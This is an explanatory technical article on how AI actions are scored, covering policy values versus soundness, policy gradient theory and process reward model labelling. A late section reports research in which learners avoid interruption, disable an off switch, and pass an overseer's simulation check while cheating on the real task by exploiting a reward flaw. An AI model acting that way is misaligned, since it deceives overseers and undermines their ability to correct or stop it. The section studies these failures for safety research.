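# Policy-relative and policy-independent judgments of AI actions

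## Two questions about the same action

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their actions, which makes high-scoring actions more likely in future and low-scoring ones less likely. The overseer, the person or model that supplies the scores, can judge an action in two ways. One is to estimate how the task will turn out if this particular AI continues from there. The other is to check whether the action itself was right, as a teacher marks one line of a pupil's working.

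An estimate of how things will turn out after an action is a policy-relative judgment. An AI's policy is its way of choosing actions, and the estimate can change when the policy changes, even if the action and the situation stay the same. A check of the action itself is policy-independent because it does not depend on what any particular AI does next. The two judgments usually agree, since good actions tend to lead to good outcomes. When they disagree, they favor different actions, so what the AI learns depends on which judgment is used to reward it.

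### States, actions and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learning system learns from numerical rewards. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that picks an action in each of a series of situations, called states. The environment, which covers everything the agent cannot change at will, responds with a number (the reward) and a new state. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards for a task with a definite end. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A rollout is one sampled continuation from a given point to the end of the task.

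A language model working on a maths problem fits this scheme. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the problem plus all the steps so far, and the action as the next step. The new state is the old text with that step added at the end. The policy is the language model. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the expected return is the probability of a right answer.

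Four quantities follow from this. E stands for the average over all possible continuations, weighted by how likely they are.

- Policy value: Q^π(s, a) = E[return | start in state s, take action a, then follow π]
- State value: V^π(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Q^π(s, a), summed over the actions a. This is the average policy value of the actions the policy would take in s.
- Advantage: A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average choice in that state.
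- Optimal value: Q*(s, a) = the largest Q^π(s, a) that any policy π achieves. It is the expected return if the best possible policy takes over after the action.

Q^π usually can't be calculated exactly for a language model. The standard estimate is the average result of many rollouts from the same point, which approaches Q^π as the number of rollouts grows.

Sutton and Barto write that value functions are "defined with respect to particular ways of acting", and they illustrate this with golf. Each stroke scores −1, so the value of a position is minus the number of strokes still to come. The tee has a value of −6 for a player who only putts, because that player needs six strokes, but −3 for a player who always picks the best club and needs two drives and a putt.

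### Step A and step B

A model is asked to find the product of two numbers that add up to 10 and whose cubes add up to 280. (The numbers are 4 and 6, so the answer is 24.) It has written down x + y = 10 and x³ + y³ = 280, and it might continue in either of two ways.

Step A is to substitute y = 10 − x into the second equation. This is valid, but the model then has to expand (10 − x)³, collect terms, solve a quadratic and multiply the two roots, and it often makes a mistake.

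Step B is to write x³ + y³ = (x + y)³ + 3xy(x + y). This route is quicker, but the plus before 3xy should be a minus. As written, the equation gives 280 = 1000 + 30xy, so xy = −24. The model often checks this result by finding two numbers with sum 10 and product −24. These are 12 and −2, and their cubes add up to 1720, not 280. The model then goes back, finds the wrong sign and gets xy = 24.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model finishes correctly in 30% of rollouts from A and 60% of rollouts from B. The policy values are then 0.30 and 0.60. If the model writes each step half the time, the state value is 0.45, so A has an advantage of −0.15 and B an advantage of +0.15. Training on these advantages makes the model more likely to write B, the line with the sign error. The numbers are accurate estimates of this model's prospects, since B doubles its chance of finishing correctly, but a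 teacher marking the working would accept A and reject B because of the error.

Suppose the model improves at algebra, so that it now finishes from A 80% of the time and still finishes from B 60% of the time. The state value rises to 0.70 and the advantages swap signs, to +0.10 for A and −0.10 for B, even though the text of both steps is unchanged.

Researchers encountered this gap when they built process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue for soundness, stating that the correctness of a step belongs to the reasoning itself and "should be invariant to policy choice". They call a score based on the model's later success a false positive when it is high for a wrong step that the model then repairs, and a false negative when it is low for a right step that the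 model then fails to carry through. Those names would fit B and A, respectively, only if the score was supposed to measure soundness.

Researchers use the name "process reward model" for models that measure either quantity, so it is easy to lose track of which one a score was supposed to measure. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, point out that some papers define a process reward model as judging whether each step is correct, and others as predicting eventual success. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, would keep the name for models that judge correctness and call the predictors value models. They add that the common practice of labelling steps by sampled completions applies the logic of a value model to training a model meant to judge correctness.

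The gap also shows up in measurements. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained one model on whether its final answers were right and another to imitate human-written solutions. On grade-school problems, the two got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Human annotators then checked the working behind the right answers and found at least one bad step in 19.8% of cases for the model trained on answers, against 11.4% for the one trained on human solutions. Because the annotators sometimes disagreed, both figures have wide, overlapping ranges, and the size of the difference is uncertain.

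### What counts as sound

An action is sound if the task's rules and the information available at the time justify it, whatever happens afterwards. Turning this definition into instructions for human labellers takes some care, and existing instructions differ.

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that contains incorrect information, or one after which nobody could reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". Step B is a major mistake by both definitions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used three labels. Under its instructions, a step is neutral if it is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also makes progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. Step A is at least neutral, and step B is negative.

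Requiring progress reintroduces a little forecasting into a judgment of soundness, but the requirement had a practical purpose. In the first phase of data collection, the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there was no positive one. Lightman and colleagues report that this often produced endless runs of neutral steps that were each reasonable but barely moved towards an answer.

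Soundness also becomes unclear after an error. For example, the line "so xy = −24" after step B follows correctly from a false equation. Gadetsky and colleagues avoid the question by working only with the position of the first error, because correctness may become ambiguous after it. Uesato and colleagues judge whether all the steps so far are correct, so every step after the first major mistake counts as incorrect, including the line where the model goes back and fixes the sign.

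*Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also illustrates the contrast between soundness and value, using the equation x² + y² = 1 and the step "substitute y = √(1 − x²)". A step reward can measure the quality of that step whether or not a correct solution follows, while a Q-value predicts the total reward to come. The substitution drops the lower half of the circle, where y is negative, so a strict marker would object to it. In a problem where y happens to be positive, the omission would do no harm and would not affect a forecast of success.

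A judgment of soundness still depends on the judge. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test, which leaves plenty of room for error. Policy-independence means only that the verdict on step A, even from a flawed judge, does not depend on how good this model is at algebra.

### Two senses of "policy-independent"

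The optimal value Q* also looks like a policy-independent score. It involves no particular policy, since the best possible policy takes over after the action, and training the model does not change it. In the example, however, Q* differs from soundness. An ideal solver can reach 24 every time from either step, because it can cross out B and start again. Q* is therefore 1 for both steps, although only A is sound.

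Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, prove a theorem that seems to point the other way. Under an ideal policy, they show, values rise along a run of correct steps and fall along a run of wrong ones, with a wide gap between the two groups. Ranking steps by Q* would then sort the sound from the unsound. The proof rests on an assumption, which they call mild, that even an ideal policy reaches the right answer more easily from a correct state than from a wrong one. For an earlier correct step n and a later correct step m, their derivation gives:

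value of n − value of m = P(wrong by m, given correct up to n) × [P(success from the wrong state) − P(success from the correct state)]

The assumption makes the bracket negative, which ranks the later step higher. If the solver can always restart and recovers from every error, the bracket is zero and the ranking disappears. The theorem therefore applies to a solver that is very good but still fallible. Setlur and colleagues make a practical version of the same argument. A strong enough model completes the solution from correct and incorrect steps alike, so its success rate doesn't show which steps were correct.

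Forbidding the solver to cross anything out does not bring Q* into line with soundness either, at least while the reward depends only on the final answer. The best possible policy could still write "24" after any line at all, or make a second sign error that cancels the first. Q* can match soundness only if the reward also depends on the working, which requires someone to decide beforehand what sound working is. Q* does drop when a mistake does permanent damage, as when an agent deletes a file that has no backup. The size of the drop is the loss that remains after the best possible repair.

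Some training methods score a step by a frozen reference model's chance of finishing from there. This score stays fixed while the learner trains, but it depends on which reference is used. For example, a reference that is excellent at algebra but never rereads its work might finish 90% of the time from step A and 5% of the time from step B. Another that is poor at algebra but checks everything might finish 20% of the time from A and 85% of the time from B. The two references would rank the steps in opposite orders.

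| Score | Step A | Step B | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy value, model today | 0.30 | 0.60 | Training the model |
| Policy value, after its algebra improves | 0.80 | 0.60 | Training it further |
| Value under a frozen reference that never rereads | 0.90 | 0.05 | Picking another reference |
| Optimal value, with crossing-out allowed | 1 | 1 | Changing the task or its reward |
| Soundness | Sound | Unsound | Changing the standard of correctness |

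### Who continues, who opposes, and what the action is compared with

So far the other policy has entered the score as whoever finishes the job. There are two more ways in.

In a game or an argument, an action's score can depend on the opponent. A chess move that sets an obvious trap does well against a beginner and badly against a master, even if the same player makes all of White's later moves in both games. In Sutton and Barto's framework, the opponent is part of the environment because the agent cannot change it at will. A new opponent therefore means a new environment, and even Q*, the optimal value, changes. Chess players avoid this dependence by judging a move against the best reply.

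The score can also depend on what the overseer compares the action with. The clearest example is a win rate, the share of comparisons a response wins against a stated set of rivals. Even a complete response, which no one has to continue, will have a lower win rate if stronger rivals replace the old ones.

The advantage is relative in two of these ways, because it depends on the policy that continues, through Q^π, and on the alternatives that the policy would have chosen, through V^π. If the model in the example wrote step A 90% of the time instead of half the time, the state value would be 0.33 and A's advantage would shrink from −0.15 to −0.03, although its policy value would still be 0.30. Subtracting V^π shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order, but it can reverse the order of actions from different states. Setlur and colleagues give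 a case in which one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising state and another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. Ranking by Q^π favors the first step, while ranking by advantage favors the second.

### Feedback at each step or only at the end

The timing of feedback does not determine whether it forecasts success or judges soundness. Lightman and colleagues define outcome supervision as feedback on the final result and process supervision as feedback on each intermediate step. Sampled completions can give every step a score, but that score is a policy value, so it forecasts success. An overseer can also check every line of a solution for soundness and give one verdict at the end.

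One of Lightman and colleagues' experiments separates the effect of when feedback is given from the effect of what it measures, and finds that both matter. They trained reward models on identical sets of solutions from a small model, using three kinds of label. The first marked each step, using the verdicts of a large step-checking model. The second used the same large model but gave one label for the whole solution. The third also gave one label per solution, based only on whether the final answer was right. Each reward model then picked the best of 500 solutions to each test problem. Reward models trained with labels on every step did best at every amount of training data. Among those trained with one label per solution, the step-checker's labels gave noticeably better results than the final-answer check. The researchers' explanation is that the step-checker deals better with solutions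 that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

The labels used to train a reward model do not always determine what it measures. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model by labeling every step of a solution according to whether the final answer was right. In principle, such a model estimates the chance of eventual success. But its predictions agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. The researchers found this surprising and warned that it may be specific to their dataset of grade-school problems.

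## Why training uses the policy's own values

Training on policy values would make the model in the example write step B, the line with the sign error, more often. The argument for doing it anyway is that the model would solve more problems. With an even split between the two steps, it reaches 24 in 45% of attempts. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to B raises that to 45.3%, while moving one point from B to A, the step a teacher would accept, lowers it to 44.7%.

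These figures are calculated with the rest of the model's behavior held fixed, but a training update that makes B more likely can also change how the model does the algebra afterwards. Two classical theorems explain why policy values are still the right guide, at least for small changes.

### The policy gradient theorem

Suppose a policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers w, such as the weights of a neural network, and let J be its expected return from the start of the task. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to move w so that J rises fastest:

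∇J ∝ Σ μ(s) · Q^π(s, a) · ∇π(a | s), summed over all states s and actions a

The symbol ∇ means the gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each number in w changes. The weight μ(s) is the share of steps the current policy spends in state s, and ∝ means "is proportional to". For each action, ∇π(a | s) is the direction of change in w that makes the action more likely in state s. The formula adds up these directions, weighting each by the action's policy value and by how often the policy visits the state.

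Changing w also changes Q^π, because the policy will act differently in later states. The formula has no separate term for this because it already counts the changes in action probabilities at the states where they happen. The proof splits the effect of a small change in w on a state's value into the part due to the action probabilities, with Q^π held fixed, and the part due to Q^π, with the probabilities held fixed. The second part comes only from changes in action probabilities at later states, so applying the same split from each state to the next removes every term that involves a change in Q^π.

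The formula does leave out the joint effect of changing an early choice and a later one together. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, writes this part out. Let d(s) be the expected number of visits to state s in one attempt, and let A(s) be the average advantage, under the old policy, of the actions that the new policy takes in s. Then:

new J − old J = Σ d_old(s) · A(s) + Σ [d_new(s) − d_old(s)] · A(s)

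The first sum uses only the old policy's visits and advantages. The second corrects for the new policy visiting different states. Each of its terms multiplies a change in visits by a change in behavior, so halving an update roughly halves the first sum and quarters the second. Unless the first sum is zero, it determines whether a small enough update improves the policy.

Subtracting from Q^π any quantity that depends only on the state leaves the gradient unchanged. The action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero and the subtracted quantity cancels. The advantage is Q^π minus the state's value under the policy, so it works as well as Q^π. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, apply this result to feedback from a human trainer. If the feedback equals Q^π or the advantage, the learner converges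 to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

A soundness score generally fails this condition. If step A scores 1 and step B scores 0, the difference in scores has the opposite sign to the difference in policy values, so the update lowers the rate of right answers, at least at first. A developer who also cares about the working might accept that. The theorem concerns only the return that J measures, and here J counts final answers, so J and the policy values computed from it leave out part of that developer's goal.

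Policy values are also practical to use because a trainer can estimate them from rollouts. REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy gradient algorithms, needs only one rollout per update. It runs the policy and raises the log-probability of each action taken in proportion to the return that followed. A developer who uses this kind of algorithm to reward a language model only for correct final answers is training every step on a noisy estimate of that step's policy value. Trainers can't estimate Q* this way, because nobody can run the best possible policy.

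The same holds for success conditioning, Russo's name for a simpler method in which developers train the model to imitate its own successful attempts. If the model imitates the successes perfectly, the new probability of an action is the old one multiplied by Q^π(s, a) / V^π(s). In the example, the probability of B rises from 1/2 to 1/2 × 0.60/0.45 = 2/3, and the success rate from that state rises from 45% to 50% even if nothing else improves.

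Russo proves that exact success conditioning never makes a policy worse. The relative gain from changing the choice in one state equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the policy values to their mean. Here the gain is (0.15/0.45)² = 1/9, which matches the rise from 45% to 50%. The method changes the policy very little when the values are close together. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round lifts the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain.

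### The policy improvement theorem

The second theorem covers changes of any size, but it asks for more. Take an old policy π and a new policy π′. Suppose that in every state the new policy's action is worth at least as much as the old policy's average choice, as measured by the old policy's values:

Q^π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V^π(s) for every state s

Then the new policy has an expected return at least as high as the old one from every state.

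The values in this condition are calculated as if the old policy takes over after a single action, but the new policy actually carries on. The proof deals with this one step at a time. By assumption, following π′ for one step and then π is at least as good as following π throughout. The same assumption applies in the next state, so following π′ for two steps and then π is at least as good as following it for one. Repeating the argument to the end of the task shows that following π′ throughout is at least as good as following π. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) gives a version for policies that choose at random, which requires the new policy's average advantage to be zero or more in every state.

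This leads to a method called policy iteration, in which the trainer computes the policy's values, switches to the action with the highest value in every state, and repeats with the new policy's values. A task with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state. Each round improves on the last until no better policy exists, so the procedure ends at the optimal policy. The trainer can get there using only the current policy's values, recomputed after each change, without knowing the optimal policy's values in advance.

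This isn't possible with large models, because nobody can compute the advantage in every state, and estimates contain errors. Trainers instead limit how much each update changes the policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* cites a bound by Kakade and Langford for a new policy that follows a seemingly better policy with probability α and the old one otherwise. The new policy's return is at least the value predicted from the old policy's advantages, minus a penalty proportional to α². The predicted gain is proportional to α, so it exceeds the penalty when α is small enough. Russo describes both TRPO (the paper's method) and its widely used successor, PPO, as maximizing the same first-order prediction while keeping the new policy close to the old one.

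Training benefits from a score that changes with the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues give an example with three actions, ranked from worst to best. While the learner nearly always picks the first action, the second has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. But once the learner nearly always picks the third, the second has a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely. An action's advantage also shrinks towards zero as the learner comes to choose it every time, so training stops reinforcing it once it can't be chosen any more often.

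### Walking beside a cliff

A small grid world from Sutton and Barto illustrates a score that includes the learner's own mistakes. The learner walks from a start square to a goal square, and the direct route runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and puts the learner back at the start. 90% of the time, the learner takes the move it currently rates best. The other 10% of the time, it explores by picking one of the four moves at random. Each time it moves from a square beside the cliff, it therefore has a 2.5% chance of randomly stepping off.

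Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms. After each move, both adjust the estimated value of that move towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. They differ in the last part:

- Sarsa uses the value of the action that the learner really takes next, which is sometimes a random one.
- Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the learner takes it.

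Sarsa's targets include the random moves, so it estimates the policy value of a walker who sometimes slips. Q-learning's estimates approach the optimal value, Q*, which is the value if the walker never slips again.

Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the cliff edge, and keeps falling off because it is still exploring. Sarsa learns a longer path further from the cliff and collects more reward during training. Along ten squares of cliff edge, random falls reduce the reward by about 10 × 0.025 × 100 = 25 on average, while walking one row further away adds only two steps.

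If the learner gradually stops making random moves, both algorithms end up on the shortest path. So the better estimate is the one that matches how the learner will behave. A language model usually picks its words partly at random in use as well as in training, so it keeps making mistakes. Step A in the algebra example resembles the path along the edge because it is the right choice for a solver who makes no mistakes, but this model makes them often.

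### Where small improvements stall

Both theorems are correct, and a learner that follows the gradient exactly can still take an absurdly long time to find a better policy. A task with two choices is enough to show it. At the first choice, Left pays 0.5 and ends the task, while Right leads to a second choice. There x pays 1 and y pays nothing. The best policy picks Right and then x. Write p for the learner's probability of picking Right and q for its probability of picking x once it gets there. The expected return is:

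J = 0.5 · (1 − p) + p · q

The policy values of Left and Right are 0.5 and q, so Right has a negative advantage when q is below 0.5. That score is accurate, because a learner that usually picks y would earn less by going right more often.

Suppose p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, so J = 0.3. Raising p by 0.01 changes J by −0.004, and raising q by 0.01 changes it by +0.005. Doing both adds only another 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Jumping to the best policy, p = q = 1, raises J by 0.70. The separate effects of p and q contribute −0.20 and +0.45, and their joint effect, which the gradient leaves out, contributes the other 0.45, most of the total gain.

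Each update therefore makes Right less likely and x more likely, and the outcome depends on which happens faster. To work it out, give each choice one adjustable number, its logit. The logit of Right, θ, is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the logit of x, φ, is the logarithm of q/(1 − q). Following the exact gradient in very small steps, the two change at these rates:

- rate of θ = p(1 − p) · (q − 0.5)
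- rate of φ = p · q(1 − q)

The second rate contains p because the learner reaches the second choice only by going right. As Right becomes rarer, the learner improves at x more slowly, which leaves more time for Right to become rarer still.

Dividing the first rate by the second cancels p and gives:

dθ/dφ = (1 − p)(q − 0.5) / [q(1 − q)]

From the definitions of the logits, 1/(1 − p) = 1 + e^θ and dφ = dq / [q(1 − q)]. Substituting these puts everything about the first choice on one side and everything about the second on the other:

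(1 + e^θ) dθ = (q − 0.5) dq / [q²(1 − q)²]

The left side integrates to θ + e^θ, and the right side to half of 1/[q(1 − q)]. At q = 0.5, 1/[q(1 − q)] equals 4. So while q climbs from its starting value to 0.5, θ + e^θ falls by:

½ · [1/(q(1 − q)) − 4], with q at its starting value

If p starts at 0.5, θ starts at 0 and θ + e^θ starts at 1. With q = 0.1 at the start, θ + e^θ falls by 3.56, which takes θ to about −2.63 and P(Right) to 0.067. With q = 0.01, it falls by 48.5 and P(Right) drops to about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

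After q passes 0.5, Right has a positive advantage and p rises again. Since 1/[q(1 − q)] has the same value at q and at 1 − q, p returns to 0.5 when q reaches 0.9 if q started at 0.1, or 0.99 if it started at 0.01. The last column below gives the training time until p returns to 0.5, in number of updates times step size.

| Starting probability of x | Lowest P(Right) | Training time until P(Right) is back at 0.5 |
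|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.067 | about 190 |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | about 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | about 5 × 10²¹ |

The results above use exact gradients. A learner that estimates its gradient from rollouts learns about x only when it goes right. At a probability of 2 × 10⁻²¹ and a billion attempts per second, going right once would take more than 13,000 years on average, so in practice the learner would never do it again. Its average reward would be very close to 0.5, and it would look as if it had finished learning. The same loop helps habits reinforce themselves in training on policy values.

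Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that such delays can compound. They construct a task whose important states form a chain, with at most three actions in each state, and use exact gradients to train a policy with one adjustable number per action. The policy learns to act well in a state only after it acts well in the states nearer the end of the chain. The time this takes for each important state is at least roughly the time for the state two places nearer the end, raised to the power of 1.5. Ignoring constants, a delay of 100 updates grows to 1,000, then about 32,000, then more than 5 million. The total time can grow faster than exponentially with the length of the chain.

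The learner studied by Li and colleagues starts with equal probabilities for all actions, and its attempts begin in every state equally often. Their result shows that starting some attempts at later choices doesn't always prevent a stall. This matters for the two-choice task, where a critic could blame the stall on the second choice being reachable only through Right. But Li and colleagues deliberately built their task as a worst case, and they don't suggest that typical tasks behave this way.

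Much of the problem comes from how the gradient uses policy values, since other methods use the same values and still get past the dip. Policy iteration solves the two-choice task in two rounds. In the first round, it switches to Left at the first choice and to x at the second, which it improves no matter how rarely the policy reaches it. Right is then worth 1, so policy iteration switches to Right in the second round.

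A variant called the natural policy gradient cancels the factors that make rare actions and rarely visited states slow to change. In the two-choice task, the rates become q − 0.5 for θ and 1 for φ. P(Right) then falls only to 0.375 when q starts at 0.1, and to 0.17 when q starts at 0.01. Li and colleagues note that this method underlies both TRPO and PPO, and that the number of updates it needs doesn't depend on the number of states. It still needs good estimates of the values at the second choice, which a learner that relies on rollouts can get only by going right. Another remedy is for the trainer to use a different policy's values, because Right would score well from the start under a policy that already picks x.

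### When an overseer interrupts

If a person sometimes takes control from the learner, what happens after an action depends on that person as well as the learner. A learner that counts expected interruptions in its values may learn to avoid them, for the same reason that Sarsa avoids the cliff.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. A trip is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than it earns for sorting, which gives the robot an incentive to stay indoors. The designers wanted it to carry boxes and never intended the shutdowns to be part of the task.

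Their formal example shows how a learner can give up reward to escape interruption. The learner can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, or move to another and earn 1 per step. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, so moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If an overseer interrupts the learner in the second state at least half the time, forcing an action that earns nothing, moving is worth at most 1.75. A learner that takes the interruptions into account therefore stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

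Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the learner's policy. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it eventually acts as well as it could if it were never interrupted again. Q-learning is safely interruptible because its targets use the best next action, whatever the overseer makes the learner do. Sarsa is not, because its targets use the action the learner actually takes next, even if the overseer imposed it. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if the learner computes its target using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one it was made to take.

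These results rest on strong assumptions:

- The task has finitely many states, and the learner can reach every state from every other.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, while its random exploration fades away.
- The chance that a request to interrupt takes effect stays below 1 during learning and approaches 1 only in the limit. If interruptions always worked from the start, the learner might never find out what lies beyond them.

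Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version for an idealized learner in a much larger class of environments. They leave open whether every algorithm can be made safe so easily, and name policy search methods as a doubtful case. REINFORCE is a policy search method, and the theory above suggests the difficulty is that it scores an action by the return that actually followed, which includes the effects of any later interruption.

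*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any process that can replace the action a policy chose, including an overseer, a safety filter or damage to a robot. It compares Q-learning, the repaired form of Sarsa (called Virtual Sarsa), ordinary Sarsa (called Empirical Sarsa) and evolution strategies, a method that tries out variations of a whole policy and keeps those with the highest total reward.

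The paper proves that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values the task would have if no actions were modified, provided that the learner keeps visiting every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications at later steps but ignores any modification of the action it is choosing now. It may have no stable solution to converge to, and the paper gives an example of such a task. A method that maximizes total reward accounts for all modifications, including those to the current action.

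In one experiment, the learner chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, but 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Doing the task honestly gives a reward of 0 in simulation or 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 in simulation or 3 in reality. Whenever the learner enters the real task, an overseer runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real task, which lowers the learner's reward by 3. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules. The last two columns come from two grid worlds, one with an off switch that the learner can disable and one with a bottle of whisky that gives a small reward but makes later moves erratic.

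| Learner | Behavior under the simulation check | Average reward | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses the real task, cheats in both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses the real task, cheats in both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation, cheats in both | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Chooses the real task, cheats only there | 2.7 | Yes | No |

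An honest policy that chose the real task would earn 1.8. Evolution strategies earn more by finding a policy that behaves well when the overseer simulates it and cheats when the task is real. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their poor rewards, because the overseer catches them every time and so learns that the reward has a flaw.

Whether an algorithm ignores the overseer depends on whether its values describe the policy as the learner intends it or the combination of policy and overseer that actually acts. Earlier researchers had suspected that it depended on whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores the overseer.

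Learners that ignore modifications leave the off switch alone, but they also drink the whisky, because they leave the erratic moves that follow out of their values, just as they do with interruptions. A designer can fix this by recording the action that the learner intended and treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment, so that even Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. The designer then has to decide, for each kind of modification, whether the learner should plan around it. The fix also works only if the modification depends on nothing about the policy beyond what it would do in the current state, so it doesn't work for an overseer who examines the whole policy, as in the simulation check.

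## Scoring reasoning steps by sampled completions

Sampled completions are the usual way to estimate a step's policy value. Since late 2023, researchers have also used them as a cheap substitute for human checks of whether each step is correct. But the resulting labels forecast success, so they disagree with human judgments in predictable ways. Several teams have tried to correct the labels, with partial success.

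### The labelling procedure

The procedure requires problems with known answers and a completer, which is a model that finishes partial solutions. It has four stages:

1. Split a solution into steps, usually at line breaks.
2. For each step, give the completer the problem and the solution up to and including that step, and sample K completions. K is often 8.
3. Check the final answer of each completion against the known answer.
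4. Give the step a soft label or a hard label. The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 if none does.

The developer then trains a process reward model to predict the labels from the text. The model can score steps in new solutions without a known answer or further completions. Developers of agents, which carry out longer tasks with tools, have adapted this procedure.

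The soft label estimates the completer's policy value, Q^π. With eight completions the estimate is rough: if the true value is 0.5, the label's standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8), or about 0.18. The hard label records only whether the completer succeeded at least once. If the completer's policy value is q, then:

P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − q)^K

In the example of the two numbers that add up to 10, the model finishes correctly 30% of the time from step A, which is sound, and 60% of the time from step B, which has a sign error. If that model is the completer and K is 8, step B usually gets the higher soft label. Step A gets a hard label of 1 in 94% of cases and step B in more than 99.9%, so both steps are almost always labeled correct.

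### Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM

Human step labels are expensive. The best-known collection is PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels and was gathered by Lightman and colleagues for their work on process supervision. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with a 7-billion-parameter model that completed the solution from each step. They defined a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which describes its value rather than its soundness. Using eight completions per step, they labelled about 440,000 solutions to grade-school and competition problems.

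To check the method, Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from grade-school maths solutions by hand. Hard labels based on four completions from a 70-billion-parameter model agreed with the hand labels 86% of the time. Sampling more completions made the hard labels less accurate, which they attributed to wrong steps from which the model still reached the correct answer.

The procedure takes a lot of computing. A solution with 16 steps needs 128 completions if K is 8. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced the computing needed with OmegaPRM, a method that finds the first error by binary search. It samples completions from the middle of a solution that ended in a wrong answer. If any succeeds, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half.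 Four rounds are enough for 16 steps, so the search needs 32 completions. OmegaPRM also stores the completions and searches them for errors. It produced 15 million labels with the same amount of computing that the older method used to produce 200,000.

The search relies on the completer never recovering from an error. Suppose a 16-step solution has an error at its fifth step, step B, and another at its twelfth that the completer cannot repair. The completer often repairs B, so some completions from the eighth step succeed. The search then moves to the second half, identifies the twelfth step as the first error, and labels step B correct.

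Both teams reported that reward models trained on their labels did better than those trained on PRM800K. In one test by Luo and colleagues, Google's Gemini Pro wrote 64 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and a reward model weighted the vote among the answers. The weighted vote was right on 69.4% of problems when the reward model was trained on OmegaPRM labels and 67.6% when it was trained on PRM800K. An unweighted vote was right on 67.2%.

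These results are weak evidence that completers label steps better than people do. The solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suggest that their labels did better partly because they matched the style of the models under test and partly because there were four times as many. Both teams measured success by final answers, which a good forecaster can predict without knowing which steps are sound.

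### Two kinds of labelling error

As measures of soundness, the labels are too high for wrong steps that the completer repairs and too low for right steps that it fails to finish. (Some researchers argue that steps should be scored by progress towards the answer, in which case neither label is a mistake.)

Xie and colleagues give an example of each error from a reward model trained on hard labels. The model gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step containing the false claim that 481 is prime (it equals 13 × 37). It gave 40.3 to a correct step in another solution, the conversion of the base-3 number 212 to 23.

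Raising K makes the hard label less likely to reject right steps but more likely to accept wrong ones. Suppose the completer has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer after a wrong step in one problem and after a right step in a much harder one. With 4 completions, the hard label marks the wrong step as correct 19% of the time and the right step as incorrect 81% of the time. With 64 completions, the figures are 96% and 4%. No choice of K separates the two steps, because the completer is equally likely to succeed after either.

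*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to maths problems in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. It labelled every step using eight completions from each of four models, then compared the first step from which no completion reached the correct answer with the first step people had marked as wrong.

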